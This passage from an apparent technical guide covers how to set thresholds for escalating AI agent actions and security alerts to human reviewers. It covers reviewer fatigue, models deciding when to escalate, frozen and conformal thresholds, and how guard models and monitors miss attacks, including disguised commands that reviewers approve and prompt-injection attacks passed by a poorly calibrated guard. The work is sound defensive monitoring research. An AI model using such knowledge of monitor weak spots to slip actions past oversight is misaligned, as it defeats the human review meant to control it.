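The lowest-cost policy was to send almost every action to a person, which is unsurprising given the costs and the data. Under this table, an action is worth escalating if it has at least a 1-in-6 chance of needing approval or a 1-in-50 chance of needing to be blocked. Two thirds of the actions in the set needed one or the other, so even a scorer with no information would escalate every action. In ordinary traffic, where most actions are safe, the same costs could lead to a very different policy. Turan acknowledges that the 50-to-1 ratio is a choice and that a less extreme ratio would change the result.

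To see how far reviewers might disagree about the labels, Turan had a language model play a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. A detection rate can therefore depend heavily on whose labels are used, although these figures don't estimate how much real reviewers disagree, because the prompts gave the three personas different attitudes to risk. A team should have at least two people label part of its threshold-setting data and settle their disagreements before it calculates any costs.

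Turan then simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Capacity *C* | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
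| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, fewer dangerous actions got through when the system escalated about two thirds of actions than when it escalated all of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. Because the simulation makes each review reduce the quality of later ones, some reviews predictably do more harm than good. The percentages in the table depend on the invented fatigue curve and the 125 actions, so neither 64% nor 72% is a suitable target.

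Evidence from real reviewers is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code submitted by AI agents to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the study didn't measure whether they approved more bad code. The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their work was reasonable.

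In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, testers made more errors later in a session. But they missed most dangerous actions even at the start, whereas Turan's simulation begins with a perfect reviewer. Missing that many when fresh is a bigger problem than fatigue, and escalating fewer cases wouldn't solve it.

Imperfect review can go straight into the cost formula. If a review costs *r*, the harm costs *L*, and reviewers stop a share *e* of the harmful cases they see, a review is worth its cost when *p* × *e* × *L* ≥ *r*, so:

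*t* = *r* / (*e* × *L*)

With a review cost of 1 and a harm of 50, the threshold is 0.02 if reviewers stop every dangerous action. It rises to about 0.15 if they stop only 13.6% of them, the overall rate in Anthropic's experiment. Poor reviewers are therefore worth consulting only about the riskier cases, and the system needs another defence for the rest.

### Language models that decide when to escalate

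Some systems have no separate risk score, and the language model doing the work decides whether to act or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same cost reasoning to this choice. If asking a person costs 1 and a wrong action costs *R*, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/*R*. With *R* = 4, the threshold is 75%.

The researchers tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions in four areas: hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most conditions the prompt also included a clue with a stated accuracy, such as a rule that was right 91% of the time. The researchers varied this accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

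These implicit thresholds ranged from 53% to more than 100%. A threshold above 100% means that a model would be expected to escalate more than half the time even when certain to be right. Related models differed widely, with GPT-5-mini at 53% and GPT-5-nano at 91%. GPT-5-mini behaved as though a mistake cost about twice as much as asking a person, and GPT-5-nano as though it cost 11 times as much. Nobody had chosen either ratio, and a team that replaced one model with the other would change its escalation policy without intending to.

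The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low in one condition and 27 points too high in another.

Telling a model the costs helped most when it was also allowed to reason. The table shows how often two models made the right choice when a mistake cost four times as much as escalating.

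| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its result to almost 100%, including on film preferences, which weren't in the training data. But this test left out the difficult part of real use, which is knowing the chance of being right. The prompt stated the accuracy and the cost ratio, so the model only had to multiply them and compare the product with 1. When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, the result fell to about 84% and the model made up accuracy figures.

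The models in the study are no longer the newest, so their thresholds are mainly of historical interest. A team can still use the study's method to measure how often any new model escalates at several known levels of accuracy before letting it decide when to ask for help.

### When high risk doesn't mean review will help

All of these rules assume that riskier cases benefit more from intervention. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false for AI agents. Two agents may be equally likely to fail, but a stronger model could prevent one failure when it is already too late to prevent the other.

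In an experiment in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, an agent's work was replayed up to a certain point and then continued in three ways from the same state: letting the agent carry on, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Each option was valued by whether the task succeeded and how much effort it took, with quitting worth zero. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. These two groups had similar risk scores, so a threshold on risk can't separate them.

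Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the average loss compared with the best available action stayed at 0.318, even after the researchers chose new thresholds. The loss didn't change because a strictly increasing correction like this one leaves the cases in the same order.

Training a score to predict the value of handing over, rather than the risk of failure, reduced the average loss from 0.513 to 0.094 with the same inputs and type of model. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. The controller based on failure risk handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%.

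Part of the failure-risk controller's loss came from poorly chosen thresholds. In the main comparison, its loss was 0.506, while the best controller's was 0.110. Thresholds picked in hindsight from the test results would have reduced its loss to 0.275, closing more than half the gap. No real team could pick thresholds that way, but the result suggests that a risk score with a well-chosen threshold is more competitive than the main comparison implies.

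The study is about failed tasks rather than attacks, and quitting a household task achieves nothing, whereas blocking a malicious action prevents harm. But the same problem arises when a security system can allow an action, send it to a reviewer or block it. Suppose a missed harmful action costs 50, a review costs 1 and blocking a harmless action costs 5. Two actions each have a 30% chance of being harmful. One is a readable command, and reviewers stop 90% of harmful commands like it. The other is heavily disguised, and reviewers stop only 5% of harmful actions like it.

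| Expected cost | Readable command | Disguised command |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 2.5 | 15.25 |
| Block | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The readable command should go to a reviewer, and the disguised one should be blocked. Reviewing the disguised command is slightly worse than allowing it, because the reviewer would almost certainly approve it.

A risk threshold is still adequate when an intervention works about equally well on all harmful cases and the harms are similar in size. Automatic blocking often meets the first condition. Zhang and colleagues note that if an intervention always succeeds, the controller needs only the probability of failure. With perfect reviewers and the costs above, two risk thresholds would be enough. The system would allow cases below 0.02, send those from 0.02 to 0.8 to review, and block those above 0.8, where a wrongful block is unlikely enough that blocking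 has a lower expected cost than review.

A risk threshold may also be good enough when the intervention is too weak to make much difference. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, training on the value of intervention reduced the average loss by just 0.029 and 0.019, and the second reduction could be due to chance. To find out whether a risk threshold is enough, a team can send a sample of high-scoring cases it knows to be harmful through normal review and record how often reviewers stop each type. If the rates are similar, one risk threshold is enough. If they differ widely, the types that reviewers rarely stop need a different response, such as automatic blocking.

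## Fixing the threshold before the results are seen

If a team chooses a threshold using the test data, the test result can be misleading even if the rule for choosing is sensible. The threshold that does best on a set of cases does so partly by chance, so those cases can't be used to measure how well it will do on new ones. The team can avoid this by using a frozen threshold, which it records before the test results exist and then applies unchanged.

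### How choosing afterwards flatters a score

Suppose a score has no connection with harm, and a team tests it on 20 harmful and 20 harmless cases. At any threshold fixed in advance, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate on average, so the expected Youden index (detection rate minus false-positive rate) is zero. But if the team tries every threshold and reports the one with the highest index, that index will usually be above zero. By chance, some stretch at the top of the ranking will usually hold more harmful cases than harmless ones, and the chosen threshold falls just below it.

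To work out the size of the effect, go down the ranking from the highest score. Each harmful case raises the index by 1/20 and each harmless case lowers it by 1/20, in random order. The index starts and ends at zero, and the team reports its highest point along the way. With *n*₁ harmful and *n*₀ harmless cases, the large-sample formula for the expected value of that highest point is:

expected best index ≈ √(π/8) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀) ≈ 0.63 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀)

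With 20 cases of each kind, the formula gives an average index of 0.20. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that pass, equals (1 + index)/2, so the useless score appears to have a balanced accuracy of 60% when the true figure is 50%. The formula's result is slightly too high for samples this small, and an exact calculation for scores without ties gives an average index of 0.17, or 59%. About one such test in six would produce an index of at least 0.3, which corresponds to an apparent balanced accuracy of at least 65%.

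| Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Expected best index of a useless score | Apparent balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 20 | 980 | 0.14 | 57% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.09 | 54% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 51% |

Halving the bias takes four times as many cases of both kinds. Adding only harmless cases doesn't help much. In the second row, which has the same mix as the running example, the expected index would be 0.14 even with unlimited harmless cases, because only 20 cases are harmful.

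### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose the cutoff above which a test result counts as positive. Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated studies of different sizes, with different score distributions and shares of ill patients. They chose the cutoff with the highest Youden index in each study and compared the apparent accuracy with the true accuracy. When the test truly detected 84% of ill patients and cleared 84% of healthy ones, both figures appeared to be about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the distributions mattered little at a given sample size. Some other ways of choosing the cutoff reduced the bias, but they did worse when their statistical assumptions were wrong.

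*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with real data. The researchers pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression. In the pooled data, a cutoff of 8 had the highest Youden index and detected 80.4% of cases. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and treated each sample as a separate study.

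| People per sample | Average error in the detection rate, best cutoff in each sample | Average error, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 points |
| 200 | +4.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 500 | +2.2 points | +0.1 points |
| 1,000 | +1.8 points | −0.1 points |

The average error in the false-positive rate stayed below one point at every size. The bias was mainly in the detection rate, partly because people with depression were the smaller group. Security tests usually have few harmful cases too, so a threshold chosen after the results are seen will tend to exaggerate the detection rate most.

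The best cutoff also ranged from 2 to 21 across samples of 100 people, although every sample came from the same population. Researchers can easily mistake this variation for a real difference between groups. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which 76% found a best cutoff other than the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using their cutoff for their own population. A security team that finds different best thresholds for two products should first check whether chance could explain the difference.

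Some medical reviewers now count it against a study if its cutoff wasn't specified in advance. *Predicting the Invasiveness of Pulmonary Adenocarcinomas in Pure Ground-Glass Nodules*, a review of how well the size of a spot on a lung scan predicts invasive cancer, rated every study it included at high risk of bias for this reason. Those studies' cutoffs ranged from 8.5 to 17.2 mm. For their own patients, the reviewers used cutoffs from the earlier studies.

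### Evidence from computer security

The best-known survey of the problem in security, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from four leading conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently and discussed it with a third, who could settle disputes. In 73% of the papers, they found at least some data snooping, meaning that researchers used information they wouldn't have had in practice. They counted the tuning of thresholds or other settings on test data separately. An updated version of the survey, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), reports such tuning in 10% of the papers. The true share could be higher, because some papers gave too little detail about their tuning for the reviewers to judge.

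Tuning on test data is also one of the easier mistakes to avoid, since choosing the threshold on a separate dataset prevents it. But it still happens. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, warns that a threshold chosen afterwards on test data may reflect the evaluation more than the detector.

Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, measured how much difference it can make. One of the five detectors they rebuilt, PIKACHU, chooses its threshold using the labels of the same events on which it is then tested. They compared this with a threshold chosen on the first half of the period after training and kept fixed for the second half. The results on four datasets were:

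- **LANL:** The share of attack campaigns detected fell from 59.6% to zero, and the detection rate for individual events fell by 66.4 percentage points.
- **CI-2017:** The share of campaigns detected again fell to zero, and the detection rate fell by 83.6 points.
- **OpTC:** The detection rate didn't change, but the false-positive rate rose by 34.7 points.
- **Campus:** Both rates barely moved, but precision fell by 54.5 points.

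Chance can't explain drops this large. With 100 attack events and many harmless ones, the formula above gives a useless score an expected index of only about 0.06. More likely, the later traffic differed from the earlier traffic, so a threshold that suited one didn't suit the other. Part of the change may come from testing on the second half alone. Either way, the original method hid a problem that would have faced any operator, who has to set the threshold before the traffic arrives.

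A team that never sets a threshold on test data can still make its detector look better by running it several times and publishing the best run. Two other detectors in the study, Argus and Euler, set their thresholds from a random sample of training events. Zhao and Hassan ran each detector ten times per dataset, with a different sample each time. Euler's detection rate on one dataset varied by 70.4 points between runs. On another dataset, Argus detected up to 24 attack campaigns in some runs but missed them in others. Zhao and Hassan therefore recommend choosing the threshold-setting data once and stating which period it covers.

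#### A frozen threshold in malware triage

In one of the methods tested in *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a language model lists the suspicious features of a program file, and a fixed formula adds them up into a score. For each of six language models, Choi chose the alert threshold that gave the highest balanced accuracy on 197 development files, then applied it unchanged to 1,195 test files. The thresholds ranged from 1.75 to 6.1, so no single conventional value would have suited all six models.

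Choi also calculated which threshold would have worked best on the test files. Using it would have raised balanced accuracy by 0 to 5.1 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The gain is modest, as one would expect with a fairly large and evenly balanced test set.

Balanced accuracy was 10.6 to 18.3 points higher on the development files than on the test files, so a report based on the development files would have greatly overstated the accuracy. Overfitting of the threshold probably explains only a small part of this gap, because when Choi set the threshold on half of the development files and tested it on the other half, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.7 points. The development files were probably easier in some way, even though Choi had assembled both sets by the same procedure. Choi could see the full drop only by using a separate test set, since cross-validation within the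 development files gave little warning of it.

The main finding didn't depend on the threshold. For all six language models, asking the model directly for a verdict was more accurate than using the score, and it would still have been 2.2 to 16.1 points more accurate if the score had used the best threshold in hindsight.

### How to freeze a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Divide the labelled cases into three sets,** for training the score, setting the threshold and testing. If the cases have dates, the test cases should be the most recent. Related cases, such as actions from one session or near-identical files, should all go into the same set.
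2. **Choose the threshold** on the threshold-setting data, using a rule based on costs, a false-alarm limit or reviewer capacity.
3. **Write down everything that could change the result,** as in the table below.
4. **Give the record a date that the team can't alter.** One way is to send someone outside the team a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. A hash by itself shows only that the file hasn't changed, so the date has to come from the recipient or a timestamping service.
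5. **Run the test once.** If a technical fault forces a second run, report both runs and the reason.
6. **Label every later change as a later change.** A new threshold chosen after the test may well be better, but the test cases have then become threshold-setting data, and any claim about the new threshold needs new test cases.

For scorer B, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
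|---|---|
| Score version | Scorer B, version 3.1, with its prompt and preprocessing code |
| Threshold-setting data | All labelled actions from April and May |
| Rule | Lowest expected cost, with a miss costing 50 times as much as a false alarm |
| Threshold | Flag at 0.02 or above |
| Unit of decision | One agent action |
| Test data | All actions from June |
| Exclusions | None; an action that the scorer fails to score counts as not flagged |
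| Pass criterion | Detection rate of at least 80% and false-positive rate of at most 2%, with the whole 95% confidence interval within each limit |

The score version has to cover everything that affects the score, including the length of the time window into which a detector groups events. Zhao and Hassan found that changing only this length lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 38.3% on average between the best window and the worst. A team that freezes the threshold but picks the window after seeing the results is still tuning the system to those results. The same is true of choosing which saved version of a model to test. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) shows that using test labels for that choice changes the apparent gap between competing designs.

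A model version can also change without the team's knowledge. Choi's study used model names that didn't refer to dated versions, so a provider could have replaced the model behind a name at any time. One provider also withdrew two other models. A team in this position should save every raw output so that it can at least recompute the decisions later.

Exclusions matter because the cases a team is tempted to drop are often the difficult ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns against removing cases with uncertain labels from the test data. Technical failures also need a rule. For 11 malicious files in the malware study, none of the six models produced usable output, and Choi counted those files as missed. Excluding them would have made the detection rates look better, even though an attacker could exploit the same failure.

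Some teams fix their plans in advance but keep no outside record. Choi states that the protocol for an additional experiment on altered evidence preceded the results but was not registered with any outside body. This disclosure is useful, but readers have to take it on trust. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that each published result be reported with the threshold, the test cases and the data used to choose between options. If the data used to choose between options isn't identified, readers should assume that the threshold may have come from the test data.

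### Default thresholds

A default such as 0.5, or 80 out of 100, is usually fixed before anyone sees the results, so it avoids the bias described above unless someone tries several defaults and keeps the best. But fixing a number in advance does not justify it. On a calibrated score, 0.5 minimises expected harm only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and on an uncalibrated score it may be meaningless.

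*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) provides an example of the second kind of default. It tests "skills" (packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent) with three groups of security probes, covering abnormal behaviour, permissions and sensitive data. The security score is the average of the three pass rates. A score of 100 is labelled "Pass", a score from 80 to just under 100 is labelled "Caution", and anything lower is labelled "Risky". A skill that passes every probe in the first two groups but fails 60% of those on sensitive data scores (100 + 100 + 40)/3 = 80, so it is labelled "Caution".

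Wang and colleagues rightly describe their defaults as a starting point that needs refining against more skills and human judgement, but there is a risk that others will use the number as a gate. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, take a more cautious approach to a company's data-analysis agent. They say experts should review a sample of cases and check the thresholds against their own judgements before any threshold can block a deployment.

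One way to tell a reasoned threshold from a convention is to ask what would have led the team to choose a different number. The 0.02 in the record above, for example, would rise to 1/21, or about 0.05, if a miss were only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If nobody can give an answer of this kind, the threshold is a convention, and freezing it doesn't make it more suitable.

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's intended purpose. It sets no values and doesn't require a public record. A threshold of 0.5 chosen out of habit would meet the requirement to define it in advance, but the provider would still have to explain why it suits the purpose.

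Many security scores fall outside this requirement because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For example, according to a recital, components used solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure don't count as safety components. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone working to a deadline should check the text in force.

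### Reporting the whole curve

One objection to a single frozen threshold is that it yields only one detection rate and one false-positive rate, which may be of little use to an organisation with different costs or fewer reviewers. It can also make comparisons unfair, since one score may look worse than another only because its developers chose a stricter threshold.

Levis and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at every possible cutoff, because studies that report only the cutoffs that did well distort the combined evidence. A security team can do the same by publishing the full ROC and precision-recall curves, or the number of harmful and harmless cases at each score. It should mark the frozen threshold and base any claim about the system's performance on that threshold alone.

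The distinction also applies to a common way of reporting results, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers who read this figure off the test curve have used the harmless test cases to find the threshold. The figure is still useful for comparing how well scores rank cases, but an operator who sets a threshold in advance can't count on a 1% false-positive rate. Biswas's thresholds, for instance, greatly exceeded their 1% target on harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

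Readers can use the rest of the curve to find a threshold for their own organisation. The bias should be small if they work out their costs or false-alarm limit first and then look up the matching point, but picking the most attractive point repeats the original mistake. Either way, they should test the new threshold on their own cases before relying on it.

The best threshold in hindsight is also worth reporting if it is clearly labeled. Zhao and Hassan suggest calling it an "oracle" setting, since no operator could have known it in advance. If the oracle performs much better than the frozen threshold, better threshold-setting data may help. If the two perform similarly but poorly, as they did for some models in the malware study, the team needs a better score.

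## How much data a threshold needs

A threshold chosen from data is an estimate, so it has sampling error. Freezing the threshold before the test removes the bias of choosing it on the test data, but not this error. A team that sets its threshold on a few hundred cases can get several times as many false alarms as it planned for.

### The sampling error of a threshold

Suppose a team scores *n* harmless cases and sets the threshold at the *k*-th highest score. A new harmless case is equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 gaps between and around the old scores, and *k* of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the expected false-positive rate is *k*/(*n* + 1). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that the true rate varies across repeated samples according to a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, provided that new harmless cases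 come from the same source as the old ones and no scores tie.

The table shows four thresholds that all aim at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Harmless cases | Threshold set at | 95% range of the true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest score | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 200 | 2nd highest | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 999 | 10th highest | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 100th highest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

For a system that processes 10,000 harmless cases a day, the range in the second row is about 12 to 275 false alarms a day. The relative error depends almost entirely on *k* and shrinks roughly as 1/√*k*. A sample of 200 is therefore small for this purpose, because only two of its cases determine the threshold.

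Small differences in placement also matter. The earlier rule for a false-alarm limit puts the threshold just above the score in position *k* + 1, which is the third-highest score with 200 cases and a 1% limit. A threshold at the second-highest score flags the same two cases in the sample, but its expected false-alarm rate on new cases is 1%, compared with 1.5% under the rule.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated the usual practice of choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the observed false-positive rate within a limit. They drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless, and used a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true rate within the limit, and cross-validation did no better. This is expected because the method puts the observed rate at or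 just below the limit, and sampling error can make the true rate higher or lower than the observed one.

The Beta distribution can also help rule out sampling error as the cause of a high false positive rate. Biswas set thresholds for 1% false positives on 399 harmless prompts, which puts each threshold at about the fourth-highest score. The 95% range for the false positive rate at that score is roughly 0.3% to 2.2%. The rates on harmless prompts with attack-like words were far higher, so sampling error can't explain them, and a larger sample of the original prompts would not have prevented them.

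### Zero misses in 20 attacks

The same arithmetic applies to harmful cases, which are usually scarcer. If a frozen threshold misses none of *m* attacks, the highest miss rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), or about 14% for 20 attacks. (The two-sided intervals used earlier put 2.5% in each tail and give 17%.) So a vendor that reports "100% detection" on 20 attacks has shown only that the detector probably catches at least 86% of attacks like those.

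When there are some errors, the exact upper limit on the error rate (the Clopper-Pearson bound) is the 95th percentile of a Beta(*e* + 1, *m* − *e*) distribution, where *e* is the number of errors in *m* cases. To show that a miss rate is below 5%, a team needs 59 attacks with no misses, 93 with one miss or 124 with two. The attacks need to be independent, not rewordings of the same one.

### When the amount of data sets the alarm rate

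Some detectors set the threshold at the highest score among *N*_val harmless validation cases. This is the *k* = 1 case, and its expected false-positive rate is 1/(*N*_val + 1). Among *N*_test harmless test cases, the expected number of false alarms is *N*_test/(*N*_val + 1).

*Where the Numbers Come From* examines this rule in provenance-based intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in records of how programs, files and network connections interact. The rule is the default in PIDSMaker, a shared software framework for such detectors. Moon, Kim and Pyeon took one trained model and one day of validation data, and recomputed the threshold from random subsets of that data. As they cut the validation data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, even though the model and test scores stayed the same.

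In this procedure, the amount of validation data determines the false alarm rate, and nobody decides what rate is acceptable. If traffic is steady, a day of validation data leads to about one false alarm a day and a week of data to about one a week, whether the detector is good or bad. A team that collects more harmless data will see fewer false alarms and may conclude that its detector has improved, when the team has only raised the threshold and may now be missing more attacks. Comparing two detectors whose thresholds were set with different amounts of validation data is misleading for the same reason.

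The rate is also very unstable. With *k* = 1, the 95% range runs from about 0.025 to 3.7 times the expected rate. If the validation data contains a single undetected attack, that attack's score may become the threshold.

The experiment covers one model on one host, so the figure of 464 is weak evidence about other systems. These detectors also score a file or program by its highest score over several time windows, so a longer test period can raise scores and produce more false alarms than the formula predicts. The remedy is to choose the false-positive rate first and then set *k* to match. More data will then make the rate more precise without changing its target.

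### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods do this with a stated guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the general technique, which works with any model and any distribution of data. Papers in this field call the threshold-setting data a "calibration set", although the method doesn't make scores calibrated. For flagging harmful cases with a false-positive limit of *α*, the steps are:

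1. Train the scorer and stop changing it.
2. Score *n* harmless cases that the scorer has never seen.
3. For each new case, count how many of the *n* score at least as high, add one and divide by *n* + 1. The result is the conformal *p*-value.
4. Flag the case if its *p*-value is at most *α*.

This is the same as flagging every case that scores above the *k*-th highest harmless score, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. For scorer B, this flags 30 actions with a 5% limit and none with a 1% limit, the same as under the earlier false-alarm rule.

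These steps guarantee that a new harmless case has at most a probability *α* of being flagged. The guarantee holds even for a useless score, which would flag harmful cases at the same low rate. The probability is an average over all the samples a team might have drawn. With 200 harmless cases and a 1% limit, about 40% of teams would flag more than 1% of harmless cases in the long run, balanced by others whose rate is well below 1%. Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee on average may not satisfy a company that has one expensive dataset and will use it for years.

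Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the true rate is within the limit with a chosen confidence. If the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* harmless scores, the chance that its true false-positive rate exceeds *α* is at most:

sum over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1 of C(*n*, *j*) × *α*^*j* × (1 − *α*)^(*n* − *j*)

The team sets the threshold at the *k*th-highest harmless score, using the largest *k* for which the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds the limit is at most 5%. With 1,000 harmless cases and a 1% limit, that is the fifth-highest score, where the chance is about 3%. At the tenth-highest, it would be about 46%. The stricter threshold lowers the expected false-positive rate to 0.5%, but it also catches fewer harmful cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the method needs a minimum sample size, because if the highest score fails the 5% condition,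 no lower score can meet it.

A different version limits the share of false alarms among flagged cases, which is one minus precision. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for handling many tests at once, works with conformal *p*-values. For a batch of *m* cases and a limit *q*, the procedure sorts the *p*-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position *j* where the *p*-value is at most *jq*/*m*, and flags the first *j* cases. On average over samples and batches, at most a share *q* of the flags are false.

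The rarer attacks are, the more harmless cases the team needs to detect them. No conformal *p*-value can be below 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of harmless cases in the sample. Suppose a batch of 1,000 actions includes 20 harmful ones that all score higher than every harmless case in the sample. To flag them with a 10% limit on false alarms, the team needs 1/(*n* + 1) to be at most 20 × 0.1/1,000, which requires at least 499 harmless cases. If the batch includes only two harmful actions, the team needs at least 4,999.

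The *p*-values in a batch also depend on one another because they all come from the same sample, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence, but some other methods don't. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, which combines *p*-values to test whether a batch contains any unusual case, can raise far too many false alarms. With large samples and three new cases for every case in the original sample, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

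### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The method assumes that a threshold's error rate exceeds the limit until the data provide enough evidence against that. It works for many kinds of error rate, including some that both rise and fall as the threshold increases.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, apply the method to systems that must allow or block each case without asking a person. They limit the share of harmful cases among those the system passes, known as the false omission rate. The procedure is:

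1. Choose the limit *α* and an error level *δ*, which is the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that breaks the limit.
2. Using other data, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient.
3. For the first candidate, count the cases it passes in the threshold-setting data, *N*, and the harmful ones among them, *K*.
4. Calculate the probability of seeing *K* or fewer harmful cases in *N* if the true share were exactly *α*.
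5. If this probability is at most *δ*, approve the candidate and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
6. Use the most lenient approved threshold. If there is none, block everything.

If the limit is 5% and *δ* is 10%, a threshold that passes 100 cases, one of them harmful, is approved. The probability of seeing at most one harmful case would be 3.7% if the true share were 5%, which is below *δ*. With two harmful cases, the corresponding probability is 11.8%, so the procedure stops, even though the observed share is only 2%. Even with no harmful cases, approval requires at least 45 passed cases for a 5% limit and 22 for a 10% limit.

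Testing many thresholds would normally increase the chance of approving a bad one by luck, but testing them in a fixed order prevents this. To approve any bad threshold, the procedure must approve the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. This guarantee fails if someone chooses the order after looking at the data used to set the threshold.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three rules for setting a threshold on 47 model-dataset pairs, using six limits from 5% to 50%. Four of the six datasets covered content moderation, prompt injection and unsafe agent behaviour, and the other two document search. The first rule treats the score as a calibrated probability and sets the threshold equal to the limit. The second picks the threshold that passes the most harmless cases while keeping the observed share of harmful ones within the limit.

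| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Over the limit in the test | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Best observed threshold | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The second rule fails about half the time, for the same reason as the thresholds in Tong and colleagues' simulation. The first can fail much worse. On the prompt-injection dataset, where half the prompts were attacks, the guard model Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.968 but gave very low scores. With the limit and the threshold both set at 5%, 47.2% of the prompts it passed were attacks, so it was stopping almost nothing. Learn then Test produced a threshold for the same scores at which 3.1% of passed prompts were attacks and 77.3% of harmless prompts still got through.

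However, the method often returns no threshold. At the 5% limit, it approved one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. The 7.8% figure isn't a direct check of the 10% error level, because the guarantee counts settings with no approved threshold as successes. Counted that way, 12 of 282 settings (4.3%) exceeded the limit. The tests had only 250 to 1,050 cases, so some of those 12 may actually have been within the limit, and other settings may have exceeded it undetected.

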